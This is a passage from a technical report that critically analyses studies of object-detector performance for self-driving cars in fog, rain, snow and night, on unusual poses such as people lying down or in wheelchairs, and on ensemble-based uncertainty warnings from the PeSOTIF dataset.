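Combining sensors can help in recorded bad weather. Pettersen and Zhu cite *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, a 2020 study by Bijelic and colleagues. Their network combined data from several sensors and maintained its performance in kinds of weather it had not been trained on.

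### Five detectors on recorded weather

The ACDC dataset (Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues, 2021) offers a direct test on recorded weather. It contains about 4,000 annotated images from drives in Switzerland, divided equally among fog, night, rain and snow. The images come only from the parts of each drive in which the condition was intense, and each shows only one condition, so the foggy images were taken in daytime without rain or snow.

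In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American collection of driving videos. They measured each detector's mAP50 on 3,563 other clear images from BDD100K and then, without further training, on ACDC. The table gives the percentage of the clear-weather score that each detector lost on ACDC.

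| Detector | Clear mAP50 | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Taken at face value, night halves a detector's performance and fog does almost nothing. Both conclusions depend heavily on a few buses and trucks.

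### What a few buses and trucks do to the average

Mahin and colleagues average the scores for cars, persons, buses and trucks, and each class counts equally however many objects it contains. At night, the test images contain 2,000 cars but only 22 trucks. For YOLO11m, the best of the five in clear weather, the night result comes about as follows:

| Class | Objects at night | Clear | Night | Loss |
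|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,000 | 0.831 | 0.652 | 22% |
| Person | 829 | 0.639 | 0.418 | 35% |
| Bus | 57 | 0.623 | 0.139 | 78% |
| Truck | 22 | 0.634 | 0.057 | 91% |
| Mean of all four | | 0.682 | 0.317 | 54% |
| Mean of car and person | | 0.735 | 0.535 | 27% |

The last row comes from (0.831 + 0.639)/2 = 0.735 and (0.652 + 0.418)/2 = 0.535, a loss of 0.200/0.735, or 27%. Buses and trucks make up less than 3% of the objects at night but account for almost three quarters of the loss in the four-class average. YOLO11m found 5 of the 22 trucks, and finding one more would have raised its truck recall by 4.5 percentage points.

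The steep drop in detector performance on buses and trucks at night may be real, because a dark truck on an unlit road is hard to see. But 22 trucks, perhaps from only a few streets, are too few to measure how large the drop is. The losses for cars and people are measured on far more objects, and night is still the worst condition for both.

In fog, the classes with few examples distort the average in the other direction. The foggy images contain only 23 buses, and YOLO11m scored higher on them than on buses in clear weather (0.693 against 0.623). That gain and a smaller one for trucks more than offset a fall from 0.639 to 0.573 for persons, so the four-class average rose slightly. Mahin and colleagues record any gain as a loss of zero. The next table shows the same detector's scores by class.

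| YOLO11m, loss against clear weather | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four classes | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Cars and persons | 5% | 14% | 4% | 27% |
| Cars | 1% | 6% | 0% | 22% |
| Persons | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% |

The score for persons fell by 9% to 13% in fog with each of the five detectors. A drop this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance, although all five were tested on the same 238 persons. Recall fell more than the score did. YOLO11m found 55% of the annotated persons in clear weather, 45% in fog, 42% in rain and 36% at night. Many of those it missed in clear weather were presumably small and distant.

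The rain figures are also less certain, because Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images but ACDC contains only about 1,000. Their set may include duplicates or images from other conditions, and either would affect the result.

### Comparing the detectors

DETR has the largest percentage losses, but it was already weak in clear weather, where its score of 0.280 was less than half that of YOLO11m. At night DETR fell by 0.176 points to 0.104, while YOLO11m lost 0.365 points and still scored three times as high. Because DETR's clear-weather score is so low, its percentage loss is a poor measure of how well the design handles darkness. Mahin and colleagues trained all five detectors for 100 passes through the data at the same initial learning rate, and these settings may have suited DETR poorly.

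Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, an average of 80% over the four conditions. YOLO11m kept 75%, but it started higher and outscored Faster R-CNN in every condition. For a car on a rainy night, the detector's remaining performance matters more than the percentage retained. Mahin and colleagues trained each detector only once, so differences of a few points could come from randomness in training.

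They also grouped the output boxes by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct boxes. This gives the expected calibration error, which is ideally zero. YOLO11m's error was 0.021 in clear weather and 0.014 at night, so its confidence scores matched its results slightly better at night. DETR's error rose from 0.438 to 0.579. A low error does not mean that a detector's confidence scores reveal its failures, because the measure covers only boxes that the detector outputs. The 64% of persons that YOLO11m missed at night counted only if it produced a poorly placed or low-scoring box for them.

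### A baseline from another country

The clear images come from BDD100K and all the others from ACDC, so the camera, the country and the traffic change along with the weather. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded ACDC with a consumer GoPro camera, which they mounted behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow and in front of the windscreen at night. American and Swiss buses also look different, so unfamiliar vehicles may explain part of the loss of more than 50% for buses in rain and snow.

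The change of dataset can also hide a loss. The clear BDD100K test images contain about 11 annotated cars each, and the foggy ACDC images about four. If ACDC's Swiss scenes are less crowded and their cars easier to find, the detectors might have scored above their BDD100K baseline on those roads in clear weather. A loss from fog would then bring them back to the baseline, and the comparison would not show it. The unchanged score for cars in snow fits this explanation but does not prove it.

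ACDC allows a better comparison. Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route again on a clear day and have since annotated about 1,500 images from those drives. Testing the same detectors on these images would keep the camera, country and roads the same, so the weather would be the main difference.

### Why fog seems harmless in one test and dangerous in another

Fog was one of the two worst conditions in CARLA, but Pettersen and Zhu found that YOLO tolerated a higher percentage of fog than of rain or snow. ACDC's foggy images barely reduced the five detectors' average performance. Differences in fog density could explain much of this disagreement. An object 40 metres away keeps 9% of its contrast when visibility is 50 metres, 55% at 200 metres and 79% at 500 metres, yet a driver might call any of these fogs intense.

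The distance of the objects matters as much. With 200 metres' visibility, a car 15 metres away keeps 80% of its contrast and a car 100 metres away keeps 22%, so a test set with many nearby vehicles will show little effect from fog. The foggy ACDC images contain 401 trucks and 238 persons, whereas the night images contain 22 trucks and 829 persons, so the two sets evidently come from different kinds of road. Large vehicles stay visible in fog for longer than people do because they cover more pixels.

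Objects that fog hides completely may also be missing from the annotations. Sakaridis and colleagues had each image labelled in two stages. The annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the bad-weather image, then used a clear-day image of the same place and the original video to label unclear areas. They excluded from the scoring anything they still could not identify. The clear-day image can reveal a kerb or a building, but not a pedestrian who was there only in the fog. The video helps if she comes into view a moment later. If she never does, nobody marks her, and missing her does not lower a detector's score.

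A simulator provides the position of every object, including any that fog hides from annotators. Suppose fog completely hides 40 of 100 pedestrians on a road, and a detector finds 45 of the other 60. Its recall is 45% if the test counts every pedestrian, but 75% if it counts only those annotators could see. The lower figure is the relevant one for a planner, because the car can still hit the hidden pedestrians.

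The tests also use different measures. Vassilev and colleagues require an average confidence of 0.75 at a fixed distance. mAP uses confidence only to rank the detected boxes, so it may not change when fog lowers their confidence scores. In Pettersen and Zhu's test, confidence fell steadily as simulated fog increased. A detector can therefore lose little mAP in fog and still report a stop sign too late.

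Sakaridis and colleagues found evidence that ACDC's fog impairs segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They measured the overlap between predicted and annotated areas, averaged over 19 classes. HRNet, trained only on clear images from the German dataset Cityscapes, scored 80% on that dataset, but 38% in ACDC's fog, 45% in its rain, 35% in its snow and 21% at night. These losses also reflect a change of camera and country. Still, HRNet and the four other networks trained on the same images all did worse in fog than in rain, whereas Mahin and colleagues found the opposite for networks that draw boxes.

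### Training on recorded bad weather

Sakaridis and colleagues also retrained the segmentation model HRNet on ACDC's real bad-weather images and tested it on other images from the same dataset. The last row of the table shows how much this narrowed the gap to HRNet's clear-weather score of 80% on Cityscapes.

| HRNet | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 38% | 21% | 45% | 35% |
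| Trained on ACDC | 75% | 65% | 78% | 76% |
| Gap closed | 86% | 75% | 92% | 91% |

These shares probably overstate how much of the weather loss training can repair, because the network also got used to the Swiss roads and the camera. Night left the largest gap, as expected from the physics of photon noise. Training one network on all four conditions worked better than training a separate network for each, and such broad training need not harm performance in clear weather. The drone detector in Levy Birkental and colleagues' simulated fog lost 9% in clear air after similar training, but HRNet's score on Cityscapes rose from 80.4% to 81.2% when the team trained it on Cityscapes and ACDC together.

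People remained hard to recognise in fog even for a network trained on foggy images. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate copy of another network, DeepLabv3+, for each condition and tested each copy on new images of that condition. The overlap for persons was 54% in fog, against 67% at night, 71% in rain and 78% in snow. The researchers attribute the low score in fog to the loss of contrast combined with the few pixels that a distant person covers. Trucks and buses had their highest scores in fog, as they did with YOLO11m.

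## Experiments with unusual postures and appearances

When a detector misses a pedestrian in fog, the cause may be lost signal, limited network capacity or both. A sharp daylight picture of an overturned car largely rules out lost signal, so a detection error on it must come mostly from the network. Researchers get the tightest control by rendering objects on a computer, because they can rotate the same object to any angle without changing anything else.

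### Familiar objects at random angles

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus, a fire engine and a traffic light, each on a plain background. They tested Inception-v3, an image classifier, which names the main object in an image without locating it. It correctly named 83% of the renderings in ordinary upright views, slightly more than the 77% it achieves on real photographs, so the renderings were realistic enough for the test. When the team placed each object at random positions, distances and angles, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of the renderings for the median object.

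Distance also contributed to these errors. The random distances made many objects very small, and the correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera. A second experiment separated the factors by starting from poses that the classifier had recognised and changing one value at a time. A random turn about the vertical axis, as when a vehicle turns at a junction, caused an error in 69% of cases. Tipping the object by a random angle caused an error in 83% of cases when it tipped forwards and 81% when it tipped sideways. The smallest rotations that caused an error were typically 8° to 10°, although the starting poses were random and some may already have been close to failure.

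Alcorn and colleagues also tested YOLOv3, a detector trained on different images, on poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. YOLOv3 got 75.5% of them wrong.

A test in *Objaverse* (2022), which introduces a large collection of 3D objects, helps show how much of such a failure is due to angle. The test gives ResNet-50, another classifier, pictures of each object from 12 random angles. The network named 21.4% of the pictures correctly, and 43.9% of the objects correctly from at least one angle. It failed on the other 56% of objects from every angle tried, so angle may not have been the main problem for those. It recognised the remaining objects from about half the angles (21.4/43.9 = 49%).

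Tests on real photographs at first gave similar results. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected 50,000 photographs of household objects in 313 categories, which crowd workers took at random rotations, from random viewpoints and against random backgrounds. Recognition networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these than on the usual test sets. But *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) points out that the networks received whole cluttered scenes, although their task is to name a single object. Cropping the photographs to the object recovered 20 to 30 points, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) estimates the remaining gap at 15 points or more, which includes the effects of occlusion and unfamiliar designs as well as rotation. A large part of the original drop therefore came from clutter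 around the objects, not from their posture.

### People and networks on the same pictures

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and networks the same test. They drew 51 objects upright and at unusual angles, without a background, and asked each viewer to choose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. People first saw each picture for either 40 or 150 milliseconds, depending on their group, before a flickering pattern replaced it. In a second round, they saw the same pictures for as long as they liked. The networks included five image classifiers and seven vision-language models, which take pictures and text together.

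| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
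| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The test is harder on networks than a random sample of angles would be. The team picked almost half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them, and offered EfficientNet's wrong answer as the alternative to the correct one. The five classifiers scored 54% on those pictures and 80% on the rest. EfficientNet fails at about 14.5% of random angles. If the pictures it failed on made up that share of the test, the classifiers would average about 76%, still far below the human score.

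Gemini 1.5 Flash came within about one picture of the human result, so the gap had almost closed by 2024 for at least one kind of model. This doesn't show that a car's detector could do the same, because the vision-language models were given both candidate names and could check the picture against each, while a detector has to find an object in a whole street scene without a list of candidates. Google has not published enough about Gemini's training to explain its advantage.

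Newer benchmarks test vision-language models on harder rotation tasks. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), twelve models averaged 87.8% at detecting that an object had turned about its vertical axis, but failed systematically at estimating the angle. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), nine models did poorly at predicting what a picture would show after a half turn. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can recognise an overturned lorry. But the results suggest that a model can recognise objects well at odd angles and still judge their orientation poorly, which matters when a planner has to estimate where a vehicle is heading.

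### Small differences in posture among upright pedestrians

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. Human annotators had marked each person's joints, so a program could sort the pedestrians by posture. It separated straight legs held close together, as in standing still, from bent or spread legs, as in walking. It also separated straight arms from bent ones, and side views from front and back views.

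The table gives the results at a confidence threshold of 0.75. The last three columns give the miss rate for the named posture minus the rate for its counterpart, in percentage points.

| Detector | All pedestrians missed | Legs together | Arms straight | Side view, against front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 10.8% | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| F2DNet | 39.5% | 10.8 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| MGAN | 47.0% | 10.8 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
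| YOLOv12-X | 51.3% | 15.7 | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| CSP | 52.2% | 5.4 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| YOLOv12-S, extra training | 56.8% | 6.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| ALFNet | 60.6% | 9.2 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| YOLOv12-S | 62.0% | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4.7 |

All eight detectors missed people more often when their legs were together, their arms were straight or they were seen from the side. People crossing the road usually appear in side view, so the side-view gap affects the pedestrians most likely to be in the car's path. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 reduced the average miss rate to 22% and narrowed the gaps, but did not eliminate them.

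Cascade R-CNN has the smallest gaps in all three columns, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues call it the least biased. Its gaps are small in large part because its overall miss rate is low. Its gap for legs is 27% of that rate. YOLOv12-X has an overall miss rate nearly five times as high, and its gap for legs is 31% of that rate. Posture therefore affects the two detectors about equally, relative to the number of people each one misses.

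Rarity explains only some of the pattern. Walking legs are more common than standing ones in the dataset, and detectors find them more often, as expected if rarity caused the misses. But straight arms are three times as common as bent ones, and detectors miss them more often. Detectors may miss people with legs together and arms down because their plain, narrow outline resembles a post. Extra training on pedestrian images cut the small YOLOv12's gap for legs from 12.6 points to 6.8 but widened its gap for side views from 4.7 to 7.2.

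Hidden legs made a larger difference. At the 0.25 threshold, hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the average miss rate by 21 points, compared with 12 for an arm or shoulder joint and 5 for part of the head. A long costume or a large box carried in front of the body might have a similar effect. However, when an ankle is hidden in these images, a parked car often covers most of the lower body, so the 21 points do not measure the effect of hiding a single joint.

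The study tested only people on their feet, not people lying down or in wheelchairs. It is reasonable to expect detectors to have more difficulty with postures further from the usual outline, but differences in arms and legs are not enough to estimate how much more. Height is a further complication, because *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) found a miss rate about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and a crouching adult or a wheelchair user is often no taller than a child. A fair experiment on posture would therefore compare people of similar size in the image.

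### Upright templates and people on the ground

The design of some detectors biases them towards upright people. These detectors lay thousands of template boxes, usually called anchors, over the image in a few fixed shapes and sizes. For each template, the network outputs a class and a correction that moves and stretches the template to fit the object. Training typically labels a template "person" if its IoU with an annotated person is at least about 0.5, and "background" if the IoU is below about 0.3.

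Suppose a pedestrian detector has only upright template boxes, 0.6 metres wide and 1.7 metres high at the pedestrian's distance. A person lying across the road fills a box 1.7 metres wide and 0.4 metres high. Both boxes rest on the ground and share a vertical centre line.

Overlap: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 m²

Area covered together: 0.6 × 1.7 + 1.7 × 0.4 − 0.24 = 1.46 m²

IoU: 0.24 / 1.46 = 0.16

This is well below 0.3, so the simple rule trains the template to label the person as background. Changing the template's size does not help, because the highest IoU a template of this shape can reach here is 0.17. The same calculation gives very different results for other postures, using the rough dimensions below.

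| Posture | Width × height | IoU with the standing template |
|---|---|---|
| Crouching | 0.7 × 1.0 m | 0.54 |
| In a wheelchair, side view | 1.1 × 1.3 m | 0.47 |
| Lying across the road | 1.7 × 0.4 m | 0.16 |

A crouching person just passes the 0.5 rule, and a wheelchair user just fails it. Many detectors also assign each object its best-matching template, even when the match fails the rule. A person lying down is then matched to one template where a standing person might be matched to several, so the network still learns less from each example of that posture.

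Detectors that detect cars as well as people usually have wide templates too. A template 1.2 metres wide and 0.6 metres high has an IoU of 0.52 with the lying person, which is enough to pass. The geometric problem therefore mainly affects pedestrian-only detectors, and adding a wide template fixes it.

Template-free detectors do not start from fixed shapes. Some, including newer versions of YOLO such as YOLOv12, predict the distances from each point in the image to the four sides of a box. Others find the centre of an object and predict its size. A template-free detector can still assume that people are upright, though. The usual pedestrian version of CSP, for example, predicts only a person's height and sets the width to 0.41 times that. For the person on the ground, even a correctly predicted height of 0.4 metres gives a box only 0.16 metres wide, with an IoU of about 0.10.

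Removing the templates also does not change the training data. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' test, the template-free YOLOv12-X had the largest gap between standing and walking legs, and Cascade R-CNN, which uses templates, had the smallest. This does not show that templates are better, because Cascade R-CNN was trained on pedestrian datasets and YOLOv12-X was not. It does show that a template-free design does not by itself prevent posture errors.

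### A worker who looks like a traffic cone

Sanitation workers in some cities wear uniforms whose colours and stripes closely match those of traffic cones. A detector can usually distinguish a standing worker from a cone by the worker's height, legs and arms. A worker who stoops or sits on the ground has a low, compact outline but the same stripes, so the detector is more likely to classify the worker as a cone.

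The planner then knows that something is there and where it is, but it has the wrong idea of what the object may do. It may pass a cone with half a metre to spare, because a cone will not stand up and step sideways. This error differs from a missed object in its consequences and often in its remedy, and an error in expected motion is different again:

| Error | Example | What the planner may do |
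|---|---|---|
| No detection | nothing reported for a person on the ground | drive on |
| Wrong class | seated worker reported as a cone | steer around with too little room |
| Right class, wrong expected motion | overturned car reported as a car about to drive on | wait behind it, or plan for a gap that never opens |

The third error can affect wheelchair users even when detection works perfectly. Suppose a car's software labels a person in a powered wheelchair "pedestrian" and predicts their motion using a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, but the wheelchair is travelling at 2.5 metres per second. After three seconds, the predicted position is off by 3.3 metres, about the width of a lane. A tracker can correct the speed after several frames, but only if the wheelchair is already moving.

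*DROW* (2016) provides an example of the second error. Its network finds wheelchairs and walking frames in scans from a laser that measures distances in a single plane. It detected wheelchairs well but often reported walking frames as wheelchairs, perhaps because wheelchairs dominated its training data. It accurately located the aids it detected. When the evaluation ignored the distinction between the two aids, the results were close to those for wheelchairs alone, which suggests that much of the apparent weakness with walking frames was mislabelling. For collision avoidance, mislabelling an aid is much less serious than missing the person.

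Most pose experiments can reveal only one kind of error. The classifiers in the studies by Alcorn, Ollikka and their colleagues must assign every object a class, so they can mislabel an object but cannot miss it. Their scores therefore do not measure how often a detector would miss objects on the road. A car whose network labels an overturned school bus a snowplough may still stop, provided the detector draws a box around the bus. Khoshkdahan and colleagues count missed people but do not measure errors in predicted motion.

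Vision-language models can describe such scenes in words, and those descriptions can contain errors that a class label would hide. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DriveSOTIF*, fine-tuned several models on 1,114 images of difficult road scenes with questions, answers and captions. One shows an overturned car in the middle of a busy street. Before fine-tuning, a captioning model recognised that the car was upside down but placed it "on the side of the road". A planner that relied on that caption might try to drive through the wreck. After fine-tuning, the model placed the car on the road and added that it was causing congestion.

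Huang and colleagues measured how closely the wording of the models' output matched reference texts, which other language models had written and people had checked. These scores rose sharply after training, but they are not detection rates, because a caption can match most of the reference and still get the one dangerous detail wrong. The models are also too slow to be the only trigger for emergency braking. On a powerful desktop graphics card, the smaller of two models they deployed took an average of 0.82 seconds per image, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres. The larger took 2.78 seconds, or 39 metres of travel. Such models might still help to interpret an obstacle that other software has already found.

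### More data and synthetic poses

Alcorn and colleagues tested whether training on more unusual postures would reduce these errors. They added rendered images of their 30 objects, in poses that had caused errors, to the training data for AlexNet, an older classifier. The network's error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned a great deal about the specific objects it was trained on, but little that applied to other objects of the same kind. Confident errors on the new objects fell somewhat more, from 48.2% to 33.3%.

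This was a severe test because it used only one 3D model for each class. A network trained on hundreds of different vehicles would probably generalise better. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) explains why such a training set is hard to assemble. Leading classifiers learn from hundreds of millions of photographs, but photographs of objects such as overturned lorries are rare. Rendering the missing images requires many high-quality 3D models, which the paper described as lacking, though *Objaverse* supplied a large number later that year. People are harder to render than vehicles because a useful set has to vary bodies, clothing, bags, wheelchairs and joint angles, and include poses that a fall or collision can produce.

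Training on more ordinary photographs has not been enough. SWAG, the best of the five classifiers Ollikka and colleagues tested, had trained on 3.6 billion images, yet its accuracy still fell from 100% on upright objects to 70.1% on rotated ones. The team also reports earlier findings that networks do worst when an object is turned 90° from its usual position. Rotating the training photographs takes almost no effort and helps with objects turned in the plane of the picture, but not with those turned in depth. It may therefore help with a person lying across the road, whose outline resembles a standing person's turned on its side. It is less likely to help with a person lying along the road with their feet towards the car, or with a lorry on its side with its roof facing the camera.

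### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A car can avoid hitting an object without identifying it. A class-independent obstacle detector can estimate the road surface from lidar points, treat points well above the surface as obstacles and group neighbouring ones. Other detectors use a network to mark which parts of the space around the car are occupied. A seated worker then counts as an obstacle whether the assigned class is "person", "cone" or unknown. This removes the most dangerous consequence of a short class list, as long as the planner is cautious enough around unclassified obstacles.

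Lidar works best for large objects. An overturned lorry stands metres above the road and returns hundreds of points, but a person lying on the ground returns far fewer. At 40 metres, a lidar with rows 0.2° apart and points 0.1° apart within each row places about three rows and 70 points on a person lying across the lane, if the person is 1.7 metres long and 0.4 metres high. It places about 15 points on a person lying along the lane with an outline 0.5 metres wide and 0.3 metres high. Some 32-beam lidars have rows 1.3° apart, which leaves 0.9 metres between rows at that distance, so the whole person can fit between two rows.

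The estimate of the road surface also has to be accurate. If the estimate is tilted by half a degree, its height at 40 metres is wrong by 35 centimetres, nearly the full height of the person on the ground. A higher minimum height for obstacles prevents false braking on bumps and slopes but makes the detector miss more people on the ground. Bad weather makes this trade-off worse, because a cluster of points from lorry spray also looks like an unclassified object, and a detector that ignores class has less evidence for rejecting it.

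Some hazards remain even when the detector finds the object. Huang and colleagues include dashcam footage from China of a child hidden in a flattened cardboard box on the road, with only part of one foot visible. The human driver stopped in time. A class-independent detector may report the box as a low obstacle or discard it as too flat to matter, and a planner with no other information could reasonably route the car over it.

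## Whether a detector can signal its own failures

No detector recognises every posture or finds every pedestrian in fog, but a planner that is warned of a likely error can slow down, leave more room or hand control to the driver. Several research teams have tried to produce such warnings from the detector itself. The best-documented attempt uses a deep ensemble and treats disagreement between its networks as a sign of possible error.

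### PeSOTIF, a dataset of difficult scenes

Peng and colleagues tested their ensemble on PeSOTIF, a public dataset from 2022 designed for detectors that report uncertainty. Its 1,126 camera frames come from experiments with rain and lighting, videos of traffic accidents, and older image collections. The annotations cover 11 classes: car, bus, truck, train, bicycle, motorcycle, person, rider, traffic sign, traffic light and traffic cone.

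PeSOTIF divides its frames by type of trigger into environment and object subsets, and splits the environment subset into natural and artificial conditions. The object subset includes animals, landslips, and road users with an unusual appearance or posture.

Experienced drivers also judged from the scene whether the conditions might make each object difficult to recognise, marking 2,555 objects as hard and 2,778 as easy. A warning about a hard object counts as useful even if the detector has classified it correctly, because the detector may classify it differently in the next video frame. However, the drivers were guessing which objects would be hard for a network, and a network can fail on objects that people find easy.

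### SOTIF entropy

The ensemble consists of five YOLOv5 detectors, which Peng and colleagues trained on 70,000 driving images and 270 images of traffic cones. Each network outputs boxes for a frame. A program then groups boxes that overlap closely and have the same most likely class. The number of networks with a box in a group is d. If three networks label a worker "person" and the other two label the worker "cone", the "person" group has a d of 3.

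The program next averages the networks' probabilities for each class c to get p_c. YOLOv5 gives every class a separate yes-or-no probability, so the program adds up the entropies of 11 yes-or-no predictions and increases the sum by 10% for each network missing from the group:

H* = Σ [−p_c log p_c − (1 − p_c) log(1 − p_c)]

H = H* · (1 + 0.1·(5 − d))

Suppose the 11 entropies add up to 0.9 and three of the five networks found the object. The SOTIF entropy H is then 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, which exceeds a warning threshold of 1.0. If all five networks found the object, H stays at 0.9 and there is no warning.

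Because the penalty multiplies the base entropy, it has little effect when that entropy is low. If one network reports a pedestrian with a probability of 0.95 and the other four report nothing, H is only about 0.4 (with logarithms to base 2 and the other classes ruled out). Either four networks have missed a real pedestrian or one has reported a pedestrian who isn't there, but neither error triggers a warning.

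Two details of the calculation are unclear. The first is the base of the logarithm. A class with a probability of 0.5 contributes 1 to the sum in base 2, but 0.69 with natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, a single doubtful class can never trigger a warning, because even the largest penalty raises its contribution only to 0.97.

The other is how to average when some networks found nothing. Peng and colleagues divide by all five networks in their formula, but they describe averaging only the boxes in the group. If two networks report a pedestrian with a probability of 0.9, dividing by five gives a mean of 0.36 and an H of 1.23 bits, while averaging only the two boxes gives 0.9 and 0.61 bits. Another team could therefore implement the same method and get different warnings. Either way, H is calculated from the mean prediction, so it measures total uncertainty, although Peng and colleagues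 call it epistemic.

### Coverage and false alerts

PeSOTIF rates warnings by two measures. Alert coverage is the share of objects needing a warning that receive one. The false-alert rate is the share of warnings that were unnecessary. The last two columns are calculated from these measures.

| Threshold | Alert coverage | False-alert rate | Justified warnings per 100 objects needing one | False warnings |
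|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90.0% | 10.8% | 90 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 53.7% | 9.4% | 54 | 6 |

Raising the threshold to 1.2 avoids about five false warnings but loses 36 justified ones, so 1.0 is clearly the better choice on these images. More than a third of the objects needing a warning have entropies between 1.0 and 1.2, so a different camera or another training run could shift many of them across the threshold. The developers chose 1.0 after comparing results on the same images, so coverage on new images may be lower.

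The 10.8% false-alert rate on PeSOTIF cannot be carried over to the road, because it depends on how common hard objects are, and they make up almost half of the objects in PeSOTIF. If every annotated object is counted, the figures imply warnings for about 90% of hard objects and 10% of easy ones. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 objects on an ordinary road are hard. At the same rates, the detector would give 90 justified warnings and 990 false ones, so 92% of its warnings would be false. The actual share may be lower, since easy objects in ordinary traffic may cause fewer false warnings than those in PeSOTIF's difficult scenes.

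### Objects that all five networks miss

If no network in the ensemble finds an object, there are no boxes from which to compute entropy, so there is no warning. The ensemble's average recall on PeSOTIF was only 0.287, so this may have happened with most objects.

The 90.0% coverage most likely counts only objects that at least one network reported, because the evaluation sorts detection results by entropy, and an undetected object has none. If it counted every hard object in the dataset, it would be hard to reconcile with such a low recall. If the ensemble finds 29 of 100 hard objects and warns about 90% of those, the planner receives 26 warnings, and the 71 objects the ensemble misses go unreported.

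The recall of 0.287 may apply to a stricter confidence threshold than the lowest one, because the same ensemble has an mAP50 of 0.447. Average precision counts zero for every missed object, so as usually calculated it cannot exceed the recall at the lowest threshold. With a recall of 0.447, the planner would receive 40 warnings and 55 objects would go unreported. With either recall figure, more objects go unreported than receive a warning, but the counts are only illustrations because both figures are class averages that combine hard and easy objects.

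### Is bad weather worse than an unusual object?

The ensemble scored higher on the object subset than on the environment subset:

| Subset | mAP50 | Average recall | Alert coverage | False-alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.441 | 0.276 | 89.5% | 11.3% |
| – natural | 0.422 | 0.318 | 90.6% | 10.3% |
| – artificial | 0.630 | 0.317 | 89.9% | 11.4% |
| Object | 0.603 | 0.348 | 96.5% | 8.7% |

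PeSOTIF infers that the detector tolerates unusual appearances and postures of known objects to some extent, and that environmental noise does more harm. The scores only weakly support this, because animals and landslips lie outside the 11 annotated classes. A detector is not penalised for missing a deer, but reporting the deer as a person counts as a false detection. The object score therefore covers only familiar classes, including any ordinary cars near the deer.

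Recall averaged over classes is lower for the environment subset as a whole than for either of its halves. For a single class at a fixed confidence threshold, recall on the combined images must lie between the recalls on the two halves, so either the mix of classes or the threshold must differ between the rows. The comparison with the object subset may have the same problem. A fair comparison would use hard objects of the same class and similar size.

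### Passing the warning to the planner

Many planners receive only an object's class, position and speed. Peng and colleagues also send their planner the entropy, bypassing the software that predicts how objects will move. The planner surrounds each object with a potential field, a penalty that grows as the car gets closer. It then repeatedly calculates the steering and drive force that best balance this penalty against keeping to the intended speed and lane.

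A person normally gets a larger field than a cone. The entropy changes the size of the field in steps, shown here for an object that the detector has labelled "traffic cone":

| SOTIF entropy | Treatment | Length and width of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | according to its class | 8 m × 0.5 m |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | as a person | 15 m × 1.5 m |
| Above 1.6 | as a person, with an extra margin | 23 m × 2.5 m |

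These lengths and widths set how quickly the penalty fades, not where it ends. For a simple bell-shaped field, a car passing 1.5 metres to the side of a confidently detected cone incurs about 1% of the maximum penalty. The figure rises to 61% with the person's field and 84% with the extra margin. These higher penalties strongly favour paths that pass further from a doubtful cone.

Peng and colleagues cite the 90.0% coverage and 10.8% false alerts in support of their method, but those figures are for an entropy threshold of 1.0. The planner first reacts at 1.2, where coverage on PeSOTIF was only 53.7%.

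Peng and colleagues tested the method on workers who resemble traffic cones by filming a person in a sanitation worker's uniform. They report a warning accuracy of 97.71% on one video of 538 frames. Successive frames are nearly identical, so this is much weaker evidence than 538 separate scenes would provide.

In one example frame, two of the five networks reported a person and the entropy H was 2.07. In another, a single network reported a cone and H was 1.85. In a third, all five networks correctly reported a person and H was 1.08. Without the penalty for missing networks, the first two values would have been about 1.59 and 1.32, high enough to treat the object as a person but not to add the extra margin. With a warning threshold of 1.0, the third frame would have triggered a warning even though every network was right.

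### Four tests with a simulated car
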